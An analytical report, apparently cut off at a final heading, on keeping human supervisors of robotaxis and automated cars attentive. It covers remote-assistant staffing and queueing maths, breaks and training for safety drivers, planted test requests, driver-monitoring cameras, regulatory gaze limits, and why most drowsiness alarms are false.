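Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. Suppose each car drives for 59.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. While one car drives, the assistant has time to help 119 others, so the fan-out, the number of cars one person can handle, is 120.

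| Time between requests | Time to deal with one | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 59.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 120 |
| 58 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 |
| 21 minutes | 30 seconds | 43 |
| 84 minutes | 2 minutes | 43 |

The number of cars an assistant can serve depends heavily on how long each interaction takes. In the first two rows, each car needs help once an hour, but the assistant who takes two minutes can serve only a quarter as many cars as the faster one.

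Waymo has about 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. Two Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony.ai, have 40 and 20 cars per operator. These are staffing levels, not fan-outs, so Pony.ai's lower number does not prove that its cars are less capable. It might keep more staff in reserve, or its operators might do more for each car. The ratios would be comparable only if all three companies also published how often their cars need help and for how long.

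Waymo refused to tell Markey how many requests its remote staff receive, but its ratio of 70 people to 3,000 cars sets a rough ceiling. If each person handles one request at a time and a request takes 30 seconds, they can answer at most 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per car. If a request takes two minutes, the ceiling is 0.7 per car. At a higher rate, the queue would never clear. Not all 3,000 cars are on the road at once, so the ceiling for each car being driven is somewhat higher.

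The true rate is probably well below this, because a company that kept its assistants busy every second would have no spare capacity. Goodall (2024) gives a much lower estimate in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. He assumed that a car needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and that each case takes five minutes. That gives a fan-out of about 4,800, more than a hundred times Waymo's actual ratio.

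The comparison suggests that disengagement reports are a poor basis for estimating the need for remote staff. They count handovers to a safety driver, so they leave out requests such as a car asking someone to confirm a dark traffic light. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Waymo's cars have become worse. Either cars send many more requests than they used to have disengagements, or Waymo keeps a very large reserve of assistants, or assistants spend much of their time on other work.

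Fan-out is also an upper limit. Olsen and Goodrich note that interaction takes more effort as a person handles more robots, because there is more to remember about each. The formula also assumes that the robots are independent of one another, as Crandall and colleagues make explicit.

### Waiting in the queue

Even if cars need help independently of one another, their requests won't be evenly spaced. If 3,000 cars each sent one 30-second request an hour (assumed values, since the real ones are secret), the requests would add up to 90,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 25 people busy. But 25 people would not be enough, because requests arrive at random. Some would have to wait when several arrived together, and staff could not use quiet periods to get ahead.

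Call centres calculate the extra staff they need with the *Erlang C* formula, which Goodall applies to robotaxis. Let A be the amount of work, measured in the number of people it would keep busy (here 25), and N the number of people on duty. The chance that a request has to wait is:

P = X ÷ (S + X)

where X = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A), and S is the sum of A^k ÷ k! for every k from 0 to N − 1.

| People on duty | Chance that a request waits | Average wait, if it waits |
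|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 30 seconds |
| 30 | 25% | 6 seconds |
| 35 | 4% | 3 seconds |

Adding ten people to the bare minimum would almost eliminate the queue, and with 70 on duty it would be negligible. On these assumptions, Waymo has ample staff for a normal hour, and each assistant would be busy for about 21 minutes of it. But each would also have to make sense of 43 new scenes in that hour, one every 84 seconds, which is a lot of switching.

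Averages also obscure the cases that take much longer. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, an assistant in the Novi office called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. An assistant dealing with a collision is unavailable to other cars for far longer than 30 seconds, and a large team can cover for that assistant more easily than a small one.

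### When every car needs help at once

The Erlang formula assumes that cars need help independently of one another, but a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update can make many need it at once. If all 3,000 cars send a request within ten minutes, and each request takes two minutes to handle, they create 6,000 minutes of work. Handling the requests as they arrive would take 600 operators. Seventy operators would need 86 minutes, and the average car would wait 38 minutes for an answer and the last one about 75.

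*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models staffing at a remote support centre for driverless taxis. Using data on New York's taxis and General Motors' Cruise robotaxis, it concludes that remote support could be far more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. Remote support is more efficient because cars that need help at different times can share staff. The more often cars need help at the same time, the closer a company gets to needing one person per car.

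Many robotaxis needed help at once in December 2025, when a blackout put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Requests to confirm a dark light are occasional on a normal day but become common when hundreds of lights fail together. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

The number of stops is hard to interpret without their timing. If each had needed two minutes from an assistant, the total would have been 53 hours, which 70 people could finish in about 46 minutes. That would be manageable over an evening, but if the stops all came in the first half-hour, cars would be left standing in junctions just when the traffic signals were out. Some cars may also have stopped for reasons that no assistant could resolve, such as gridlock ahead. The dispatcher's wait is more informative, because it shows that people outside the company could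 not reach it quickly either. A car that blocks a fire engine is an urgent problem even if its software classes the stop as safe.

Companies could hire more remote operators, but hardly enough to help every vehicle at once. Goodall calculated that about 19,000 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if every car were automated. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, too many for those operators to help if every vehicle needed a person at the same time.

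Reducing the number of requests would help more. If a hundred cars send requests about a junction where the traffic lights are out, a company could apply one assistant's reply to every car nearby. It could also let the cars treat the junction as a four-way stop without requesting help. Both changes would increase the damage from a mistake. If the "No" in Austin had gone to every Waymo car on that street, several might have passed the bus.

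The outage that stopped robotaxis in Wuhan in 2026 raises a further problem, one that more remote staff can't solve. After a blackout that leaves the cars and their connection working, more assistants can shorten the queue of cars waiting for help. But if a failure disables the cars' software or cuts them off from the office, somebody has to go to each car. A car that pulls over first is a nuisance, but one that stops in a fast lane endangers its passengers and the traffic behind it until a roadside crew arrives, and that crew has to get through the same traffic.

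## Which working conditions keep supervisors attentive?

Mixing test requests with known answers into the real ones is the most promising way to keep remote assistants attentive. Safety drivers are harder to help because nobody can safely stage software errors on a public road. They depend more on breaks, training and a second person in the car. Much of the evidence comes from airport security screeners, who search X-ray images of bags for weapons that hardly ever appear.

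### Breaks and shorter stints

A break is meant to end a watch before attention fades, and attention can fade quickly. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) cites studies suggesting that after as little as 15 minutes without another task, people in automated cars can show passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do.

The European Union requires airport screeners to take a ten-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint after at most 20 minutes of searching images. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners searched images for an hour. One group took ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes and the other took none. The breaks had no effect on detection, and neither group got worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless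 ones. However, the group without breaks reported more distress.

In a four-month field study, Buser and colleagues let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to an hour and stop earlier if they felt tired. Their detection rate fell over time only when they screened many images per minute. They stopped after 35 minutes on average, and those who answered a survey said continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes. The study may understate the decline in detection because screeners could stop when tired, so those still working after 50 minutes were probably the ones who felt fresh.

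Both studies are better evidence about remote assistants than about safety drivers, because a screener has to decide on every bag, just as an assistant has to answer every request. A safety driver may have nothing to do for hours. Mackworth's observers were in a similar position, and they did benefit from a half-hour break. Stints of an hour or less may help explain why few of the Chinese safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed reported fading attention.

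The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, or AVSC (2019), an industry programme affiliated with SAE, suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving. It wants companies to adjust this for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the software, and to let drivers take extra breaks when they need them. It says there is no definitive research on shift limits for test drivers and refers companies to the limits for other transport jobs, such as 11 hours of driving for American lorry drivers. Those limits may be too long if supervising is more demanding than driving by hand, as most of the Chinese drivers found.

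Shorter stints need more staff to cover the same hours:

| Work before a break | Break | Share of the shift spent resting | Extra staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 15 minutes | 11% | 12.5% |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 20% | 25% |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 33% | 50% |

Airports can avoid much of this cost by giving screeners other work between stints, such as telling passengers how to prepare their bags. A safety driver's car stands idle during a break unless a colleague takes it over, and a driver who gets tired mid-trip still has to take the passenger to their destination. A ride-hailing driver using Level 2 assistance usually earns nothing during a break and has no employer to schedule one.

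Night work adds sleepiness and poor visibility to the boredom. AVSC proposes no separate limit for it, but cites an American rule that allows pilots eight or nine hours of flying depending on when their duty starts. A robotaxi company could similarly shorten stints that begin late in the evening. It would then need more drivers at a time when many people want a taxi, and it can't avoid night work because the software has to learn to drive in the dark.

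### A second person in the car

A second crew member can take notes, point out hazards and notice when the driver picks up a phone. AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early-stage testing. Uber had stopped using a second person some months before the Tempe crash.

The value of a second lookout depends on whether two people miss the same things. If each misses 30% of errors independently, together they miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same errors, together they still miss 30%. Searches for rare targets seem closer to the second case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites work by Wolfe and colleagues in which two people searching the same images did no better than the better of the two.

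But a second person in the car makes it harder for the driver to watch television and can wake a driver who nods off. The image-search experiments did not test these benefits. A colleague may therefore be more useful for keeping the driver awake and undistracted than for spotting hazards.

This makes AVSC's focus on early testing questionable. It acknowledges that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, yet it recommends a second person while failures are common. A company that removes the second person as the software improves leaves the driver alone just as the job becomes more boring. But keeping the second person roughly doubles the wage bill, and by then the crew has few errors left to catch.

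### Giving the driver something to do

An extra task can keep a driver awake, but cockpit experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues suggest it can also make people worse at monitoring. The safest extra task is therefore one that requires watching the road.

For example, a driver could name hazards aloud and say what the car should do about them, such as slow down for a cyclist. The driver then has a prediction to compare with what the car does, as the Chinese drivers did. This costs almost nothing, and an employer listening to a recording can hear when the driver goes quiet. However, a driver could learn to name hazards without thinking about them, just as Bainbridge's plant operators filled in their logs without thinking. Passengers might also find the commentary alarming.

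Ordinary conversation is riskier. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes a test-track experiment with a conversational agent, based on a large language model, meant to counter passive fatigue. The participants were Level 3 drivers, who could do some other activities if they stayed ready to take over when prompted. Conversation may help such a driver stay awake to respond to an alarm, but it could distract a safety driver, who also has to notice errors that trigger no alarm. AVSC wants people in a test car to talk only about its safe operation, which would allow a commentary on hazards but not small talk.

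A company can also alternate automated and manual driving. This keeps the driver's skills in use, but it may not restore attention quickly, since the effect of constant automation in the 1992 cockpit experiment continued after the automation ended. Manual driving is not rest either, and AVSC wants companies to limit the hours test drivers spend driving manually as well as the hours they spend supervising. The company also learns less about its software during manual driving.

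### Training with failures

AVSC recommends "fault-injection training", in which instructors on a closed course put the car in situations it can't handle or run it with degraded systems. The driver has to recognise the problem and take over. Companies can also use simulators, but AVSC says they should never do fault-injection evaluations on public roads. AVSC also recommends periodic refresher training because drivers rarely use these skills in normal testing.

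Such training should make takeovers faster, since practice did so in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. Getting drivers to expect a failure on an ordinary day is harder. In Victor and colleagues' study, some trained drivers still waited for the car to brake.

Telling people that they are more likely to miss rare events doesn't solve the problem either. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashcam clips a third of a second long and asked whether they contained a hazard. People missed hazards more than twice as often when 4% of clips contained one as when half did. In a later experiment, the effect persisted even though the researchers told participants about it beforehand.

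Practice with frequent targets can make people more willing to report rare ones, but Chen and Howe note that the effect wears off over a few dozen images. If the same is true on the road, a yearly refresher course will maintain a driver's skill at taking over but not the expectation of having to use it. A few minutes in a simulator before each shift might do more to maintain that expectation, although the effect might not last the whole shift.

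### Test events during the shift

Many airports build practice into screeners' work with *threat image projection*, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to roughly 1–4% of the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners inspect these images like any others, and the system records whether they spot the threat. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes targets less rare and gives screeners frequent feedback, which real threats are too uncommon to provide.

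Laboratory experiments suggest that adding targets mainly makes people more willing to report one. Chen and Howe compared two systems for finding rare targets. In one, modelled on Australian breast screening, two people viewed each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person viewed each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With the added images, people probably found more of the original targets, but they also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from clutter, and they advised against a clinical trial. But they cite two studies, of baggage screeners and of people checking for cervical cancer, in which bursts of frequent targets also improved this ability.

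Airports add far fewer targets than Chen and Howe did. Even at 4%, threats are as rare as the hazards that participants in Kosovicheva and colleagues' study often missed, so projection probably solves only part of the problem.

The evidence that projection measures performance is stronger. Buser compared screeners' projection results with 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who spotted more projected threats were also more likely to catch the real items. This shows that the system can identify good screeners, but not that it makes them better. Each screener must see about 100 projected threats before the results are reliable enough to roughly separate stronger performers from weaker ones. A study Buser cites found that a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, so screeners could recognise some of them as fakes.

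This method should transfer well to remote assistants, who also answer separate questions about images on a screen. A company could show them recorded scenes for which it already knows the answer, and no car would act on the reply. Using real footage would avoid the problem of unrealistic images. In the earlier example, each assistant handled 43 requests an hour. If 2% of those were tests, an assistant would see about seven in an eight-hour shift and reach 100 in around three weeks. At 30 seconds each, the tests would take less than four minutes of the shift.

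The tests would have to show hazards like the ones the company wants assistants to notice. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which including a water bottle in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. More practice with traffic cones may therefore not help an assistant spot the extended stop arms on a school bus.

False alarms would do less harm here than in breast screening. An assistant who is too quick to report that a school bus has active signals will delay a car, whereas missing active signals could kill a child. Tests could also delay real requests, so the software should withdraw a test whenever a real car is waiting.

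Remote staff who watch many cars could also receive test events. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a video surveillance simulation in which people missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent. Testing a safety driver this way would require the car to make a deliberate driving error in traffic.

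### What the guidance covers

AVSC, SAE and BSI publish guidance for companies that test automated cars. AVSC calls the use of its practice "entirely voluntary", and companies must follow the SAE and BSI documents only if a law, permit or contract requires it.

| Document | Covers | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| AVSC practice | Safety drivers testing Level 4 and 5 cars | A written hours policy, breaks, crew size, training with failures |
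| SAE J3018 | Safety drivers in prototype cars on public roads | Training and safe testing; incorporates AVSC's practice |
| BSI PAS 1884 | Safety operators in trials, inside or outside the car | Responsibilities, competence and training |
| BSI PAS 1881 | Organisations running trials | Operators must be able to intervene if they are to count as a safeguard |

SAE incorporated AVSC's material into *J3018* (2020) when it reclassified the document from an information report to a recommended practice. BSI, the British standards body, publishes *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (PAS 1884) and *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (PAS 1881). BSI released a draft update of PAS 1881 for consultation in November 2025, according to ISHN's *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation* (2025).

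AVSC's practice explicitly excludes Level 2, so it does not cover Tesla's safety drivers in the Bay Area or ride-hailing drivers who use Level 2 assistance. It also applies only to people inside the vehicle. A separate AVSC practice covers remote assistance and defines the kinds of events that could trigger it, according to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*.

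AVSC's members are supposed to support its practices in their own operations, according to Roads & Bridges' *AV Safety Consortium releases best practices for operator training, oversight* (2019). Uber and Waymo joined in 2023, but membership does not show how long their drivers work. An outside audit is better evidence. For example, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited test-driver procedures at Argo AI, a developer that has since closed.

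Waymo lists a fatigue management programme for its vehicle operators among its safety practices in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). To judge such a programme, outsiders would need to know how long operators' stints are, how many errors they miss, and whether they feel free to use the programme. A driver who fears dismissal, as some of the Chinese drivers did, may not want to admit being tired.

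### Cars that stop by themselves

A company can avoid relying on a person to watch continuously if the car detects its own problems and reaches a minimal risk condition without waiting for a human to respond. A remote assistant then has more time to study the scene and help the car resume its trip.

The drawback is that cars will sometimes stop needlessly. Like a human supervisor, the software needs a criterion for acting. If a company has 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, and each stops needlessly once every 1,000 miles, the fleet makes 300 needless stops a day. A stricter criterion for stopping could cut that to 30, but the cars would also fail to stop for more real problems, which is the risk Uber took in Tempe.

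Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* that some robotaxi passengers have experienced sudden stops. Pulling over to the kerb delays the passenger by a few minutes, but a car that stops in traffic can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. The problem is worse when many cars stop at once, as in the San Francisco blackout. Stopping also doesn't help with errors that the software fails to detect.

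## Can cameras and alarms detect an inattentive supervisor?

A camera can detect when a supervisor looks away from the road or falls asleep, but not when their mind wanders while they look ahead. Cameras detect drowsiness imperfectly, so if supervisors are rarely drowsy, most drowsiness alarms may be false. Alarms are therefore better used to alert a supervisor or prompt a check of the video than to punish anyone automatically.

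### From the steering wheel to the eyes

The older kind of driver monitoring system checks whether the driver's hands are on the steering wheel. It uses either a torque sensor, which measures the small twisting forces that hands apply to the wheel, or a touch-sensitive rim. Both can show that somebody is holding the wheel, but not where that person is looking.

Newer systems add a camera that faces the driver, with infrared lamps that light the face at night without dazzling. The software typically handles each picture in this order:

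1. It finds the face and landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose.
2. It estimates which way the head is pointing from the positions of those landmarks.
3. It finds the pupils and estimates where the eyes are pointing.
4. It works out whether that line of sight meets the road, a mirror, a screen or the driver's lap.
5. It measures the gap between the eyelids.
6. It adds up the results over a period of time and issues a warning if they pass a limit.

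Head direction is easier to measure than gaze, but a technical report for the European Commission notes that it gives only a rough estimate of gaze and can mislead. The report suggests using it as a fallback when the camera cannot see the eyes. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which the European consumer programme uses to rate new cars, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver looks away by turning the head, from "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move. A system that loses track of the eyes and relies on head direction will miss lizard movements.

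Drowsiness develops gradually, so systems look for it over a longer period. A common measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time in which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. Measuring PERCLOS over a minute stops ordinary blinks from setting off an alarm, but it also delays the response to sudden sleep. With a limit of 15%, a driver who had been wide awake could sleep for nine seconds (15% of a minute) before the alarm sounded. Systems therefore need a separate limit for a single long closure. Euro NCAP treats a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep.

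Some drowsiness detectors also look for erratic steering. That is little use in a robotaxi, because the software does the steering.

| Supervisor's state | What the equipment measures | How well it can detect the state |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road | Gaze and head direction | Well, if the camera can see the eyes |
| Using a phone | Repeated looks at the phone, or the phone itself | Fairly well, depending on where the phone is |
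| Asleep | Long closure of the eyes | Well, but only after the person has fallen asleep |
| Drowsy | PERCLOS, slow blinks | Roughly |
| Looking at the road but thinking of something else | Nothing directly | Not reliably |

The limitation in the last row is the most serious for a safety driver, whose mind may wander for hours while their eyes stay on the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets international rules for Level 2 systems, states that monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, made the same point in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). A camera would also have detected little wrong with the track drivers who watched an obstacle approach and trusted the car to avoid it.

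Drowsiness is hard to measure partly because it has no obvious external standard. Euro NCAP asks systems to detect drivers who are above level 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or the equivalent on another measure. People rate their own sleepiness on this nine-point scale, and above level 7 they are making an effort to stay awake. A detector that agrees with these ratings may still be wrong, because drivers don't always judge their own sleepiness correctly.

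Drivers' faces also vary and may be partly covered. Euro NCAP requires systems to work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, in darkness and with face masks. It allows a system to stop working when the driver has very dark sunglasses, a hat, a long fringe or a hand at the top of the wheel, as long as it notifies the driver within ten seconds. That is reasonable for a private motorist, but an employer that relies on monitoring would need the notice too, because a shift without alarms could otherwise mean that the system had stopped working.

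### How long may a driver look away?

Three sets of rules treat driver inattention differently. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) covers distraction warnings in new cars in the European Union. The requirement began to apply on 7 July 2024, and the limits are in *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). UN Regulation 171 applies while a Level 2 system is helping to drive. Euro NCAP's protocol is voluntary, but a carmaker that ignores it loses points in the safety rating.

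| Rules | What triggers a warning | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning, 50 km/h or more | Gaze directed well below the windscreen | 3.5 seconds |
| EU distraction warning, 20 to 50 km/h | The same | 6 seconds |
| UN Regulation 171, original version, above 10 km/h | Gaze away from anything relevant to driving | 5 seconds |
| The same | Hands off the wheel | 5 seconds, or 10 if the eyes are on the road |
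| Euro NCAP 2026 | One long look away | 3 to 4 seconds |
| The same | Several short looks away | 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |

All these limits exceed the two seconds that earlier research linked to a higher risk of crashing. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, argued on behalf of ETSC that the UN limit should be two seconds, or at most 3.5. A shorter limit would produce more warnings, many for harmless looks at a mirror or a road sign, and drivers might learn to ignore them. But a car travelling at 30 mph covers 67 metres in five seconds.

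Mütze also objects that the EU rules let drivers look away from the road for longer at lower speeds, where cyclists and children are more likely to be present. He is right that this makes little sense for safety. A car can travel 82 metres at 49 km/h before its driver gets a warning, compared with 49 metres at 50 km/h.

He also complains that the EU rules require systems to detect looks towards the lap or feet but not the dashboard, where drivers mount their phones and carmakers put touchscreens. This is slightly overstated, because the rules cover anything more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, apart from areas around the windscreen and far to the side. They therefore cover a low touchscreen but may miss a high one. UN Regulation 171 closes this gap by excluding the whole dashboard from the areas relevant to driving.

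The EU system may switch itself off while a Level 2 system with its own suitable monitoring is active. On a fast road, the driver may then get 1.5 seconds longer before a warning, even though the automation makes looking away more tempting. Below 50 km/h, the UN limit is a second shorter than the EU limit, so a driver in a city may be warned sooner.

Under UN Regulation 171, warnings also become stronger if the driver does not respond. These are the latest times at which each step may begin:

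| Time since the driver looked away | Response | Distance covered at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A visual request to look at the road, usually with a sound or vibration | 67 metres |
| 8 seconds | A stronger request, with sound or vibration | 107 metres |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take control immediately | 174 metres |
| 18 seconds | The car begins its response to an unavailable driver, which brings it to a stop | 241 metres |

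This is a large improvement on the previous UN rules, which required the system to check only the driver's hands. Mütze calculates that under those rules a car could travel for a minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, with nobody holding the wheel before the system switched itself off.

A limit on single looks does not stop a driver from dividing attention between the road and a phone. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds out of every four never reaches a five-second limit but looks away from the road half the time. Euro NCAP's running total would trigger a warning after 18 seconds of this pattern. The UN rules require carmakers to deal with repeated short looks but let them choose the method.

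None of these rules covered Uber's test car, but their limits can be applied to the crash in Tempe. The operator's last look down began about six seconds before the impact, so a warning under the EU limit would have come 2.5 seconds before it. Based on two estimates of when she had to brake to stop in time, she would have had between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds to respond. Even 1.3 seconds is well short of the average takeover time in Level 2 cars, so a typical driver could not have stopped, though braking late might have made the collision less severe. Under the UN limit, the warning would have come just as she looked up anyway.

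Warnings earlier in the trip might have helped more. She looked down 34% of the time, an average of about ten seconds in every 30, which is almost exactly Euro NCAP's limit. Her 26.5-second look on the first lap would have exceeded every limit for a single look. A system with these limits would therefore have warned her repeatedly before the crash, and it could have reported the warnings to Uber that night.

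The limits suit robotaxis less well in other respects. Euro NCAP requires drowsiness detection to work only from 50 km/h, and a car that keeps to 30 mph (about 48 km/h) never reaches that speed. All three sets of rules also apply to the person in the driver's seat, and the EU rules measure the angle of gaze from a point defined by that seat. A company that puts a safety monitor on the passenger side therefore needs a camera and limits designed for that position.

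The UN rules are also changing quickly. A first set of amendments lets carmakers skip hands-on requests in some circumstances, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). A UN committee adopted a second set in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). These later amendments strengthen driver monitoring but also let the car start manoeuvres by itself on ordinary roads.

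When delegates discussed the second set in January, China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The chair of the group drafting the amendments replied that each new version added uses and did not aim to fix safety problems. The chair of the wider working party said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations. Collecting such data before widening the rules would have been better, because the case for hands-off driving depends on monitoring that keeps drivers attentive.

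### Do warnings change what drivers do?

Warnings change behaviour, but drivers may learn to satisfy the system without paying more attention. *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study led by Alexandra Mueller of IIHS, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and the researchers looked at what they did before, during and after Autopilot's reminders to pay attention. If a driver kept ignoring the reminders, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot, which happened 16 times across the group.

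As the month went on, drivers responded to reminders more quickly, so fewer reminders escalated. But they also spent more time looking away and doing other things. The number of initial warnings rose every week, according to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*. The researchers conclude that drivers had learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps to do something else.

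A company that counted only escalated warnings would have thought these drivers were improving. It would also need to measure the total time they spent looking away.

IIHS president David Harkey blamed the way the system defined attention. If drivers learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", he said, that is what they will do. Camera monitoring is better because it requires drivers to look up, but they could learn to do that without taking anything in. UN Regulation 171 allows a system to treat a driver as engaged again after as little as 200 milliseconds of looking at something relevant, depending on the situation. In that time a driver might see a car ahead, but could hardly judge whether the software was about to hit it.

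CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that Mueller found escalating reminders using several senses very effective at changing drivers' behaviour, but said better safeguards were needed. Both points seem right, because the reminders brought drivers back more quickly each time but did not reduce how often they drifted off. The drivers might have been much more distracted without any reminders, but the study cannot show whether this is so.

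IIHS's study of Volvo's Pilot Assist found less evidence of learning but more distraction. Drivers were much more likely to check a phone or eat when the system was on than when they drove unassisted. One of the three groups was distracted for more than 30% of the time with the system on, and this share was about the same in both halves of the month. The groups had different versions of the software, but the researchers could not tell whether this explained the differences in their results.

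Regulators have found it hard to make reminders stricter after cars are on the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. According to CarExpert, the remedy was a software update with more warnings, but NHTSA later found that some of the changes were optional and that drivers could reverse them. The drivers who most need a stricter system are probably the least likely to choose one. An employer can avoid this problem by locking the settings for its safety drivers, but nobody locks them for a ride-hailing driver who uses his own car.

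Drivers can also defeat monitoring systems deliberately, so an absence of warnings does not prove that a driver was attentive.

The car can also compensate for distraction. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that issue collision warnings or brake at least 200 milliseconds earlier when the driver is distracted or impaired. At 30 mph, a car travels 2.7 metres in that time. A robotaxi company could also make its cars slow down whenever the safety driver looks away, which would protect people outside the car even if the driver ignored every chime. Trips would take longer when the driver looked at a phone, so the company would notice.

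### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company divides its safety drivers' shifts into ten-minute windows, and drivers are drowsy in one window out of 500. The company's detector raises an alarm in 90% of the drowsy windows and in 1% of the others. These values are assumed, but most people would call such a detector accurate.

In 50,000 windows there are 100 drowsy ones, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 499 false alarms in the 49,900 windows in which the driver is alert. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore:

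90 ÷ (90 + 499) = 15%

About 85% of the alarms are false, because alert windows so greatly outnumber drowsy ones that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Drowsy windows | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1% | 65% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.1% | 64% |
| 1 in 500 | 1% | 15% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1% | 2% |

About two thirds of the same detector's alarms are correct when the staff are exhausted night workers, but almost all are false when the staff are well rested. A company that improves its shifts should therefore expect fewer drowsy drivers but a larger proportion of false alarms.

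An eight-hour shift contains 48 windows, so a driver who is never drowsy still gets a false alarm about every second shift. If the company suspended drivers automatically after three alarms, it would suspend this one after six or seven shifts on average.

Requiring a second alarm about the same window adds little, because a driver whose eyes look half-closed to the software in one picture will look that way in the next. If the errors were independent, two alarms would be right 94% of the time. The second check needs to be of a different kind, such as a person watching the video.

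The 50,000 windows represent about 8,300 hours of driving, and a manager who spent a minute on each of the 589 alarms could review them all in less than ten hours. Uber's managers left most of their footage unwatched, and an imperfect detector could have picked out clips for them to check. About one clip in seven would show real drowsiness, which should be often enough to keep reviewers from expecting to find nothing. They should also check some randomly chosen clips, since the detector misses ten drowsy windows and all mind-wandering.

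The alarm is useful even though most of its alerts are false, because the chance that the driver is drowsy is 0.2% before it sounds and 15% afterwards. That is enough to justify a small precaution, such as a 15-minute paid break, but not dismissal. At these rates, the breaks would take up less than 2% of working time. Alerts about phone use are easier to check because a reviewer can usually see the phone in the picture.

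Official approval does not remove this problem. The EU rules require carmakers to design their systems to minimise false warnings, but the pass-or-fail spot test counts only missed warnings, not false ones. The test requires only one driver, who looks at points such as a knee or the gear shifter and waits for a warning. That driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair, unless the carmaker chooses otherwise. Carmakers must separately submit evidence from a wider group of people.

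Euro NCAP checks for false alarms indirectly. Its staff drive each car on the road and may withhold points if a feature causes serious problems with driver acceptance (*Driver Monitoring Test Procedure*, 2026). An employer that wants to use alarms as evidence would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own drivers and routes.

### Monitoring people at a desk

Remote staff are easier to film than drivers because they sit in steady light, in front of screens in known positions. A gaze tracker could show whether an assistant who was asked about a school bus ever looked at it. The car's software could also log when the question arrived and when the assistant replied.

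Response time alone is a misleading measure of attention. Suppose two assistants each take 12 seconds to reply, but one studies the pictures for ten of those seconds while the other spends ten on a phone and two on the pictures. Only a record of their gaze would distinguish them. A company that rewards speed may also encourage assistants to answer before they have understood the scene. Managers should be more concerned about an unusually fast reply to a complicated question than a slow one.

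As in a car, gaze doesn't show whether someone understood what they saw. An assistant can look straight at a school bus's stop arm and still answer "No". The planted test requests described earlier are a better measure because they check whether the answer was right. Gaze can then help explain a wrong answer. An assistant who never looked at the bus may need fewer distractions or a better screen layout, while one who looked but misunderstood may need training in traffic rules.

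Gaze tracking is less useful for staff who watch a whole fleet. A person with nine video feeds can look at only one at a time, so eight cars go unwatched even when that person is fully attentive. The company could check whether the person looks at each feed regularly, but the right interval depends on how quickly a car can get into trouble.

### What workers give up

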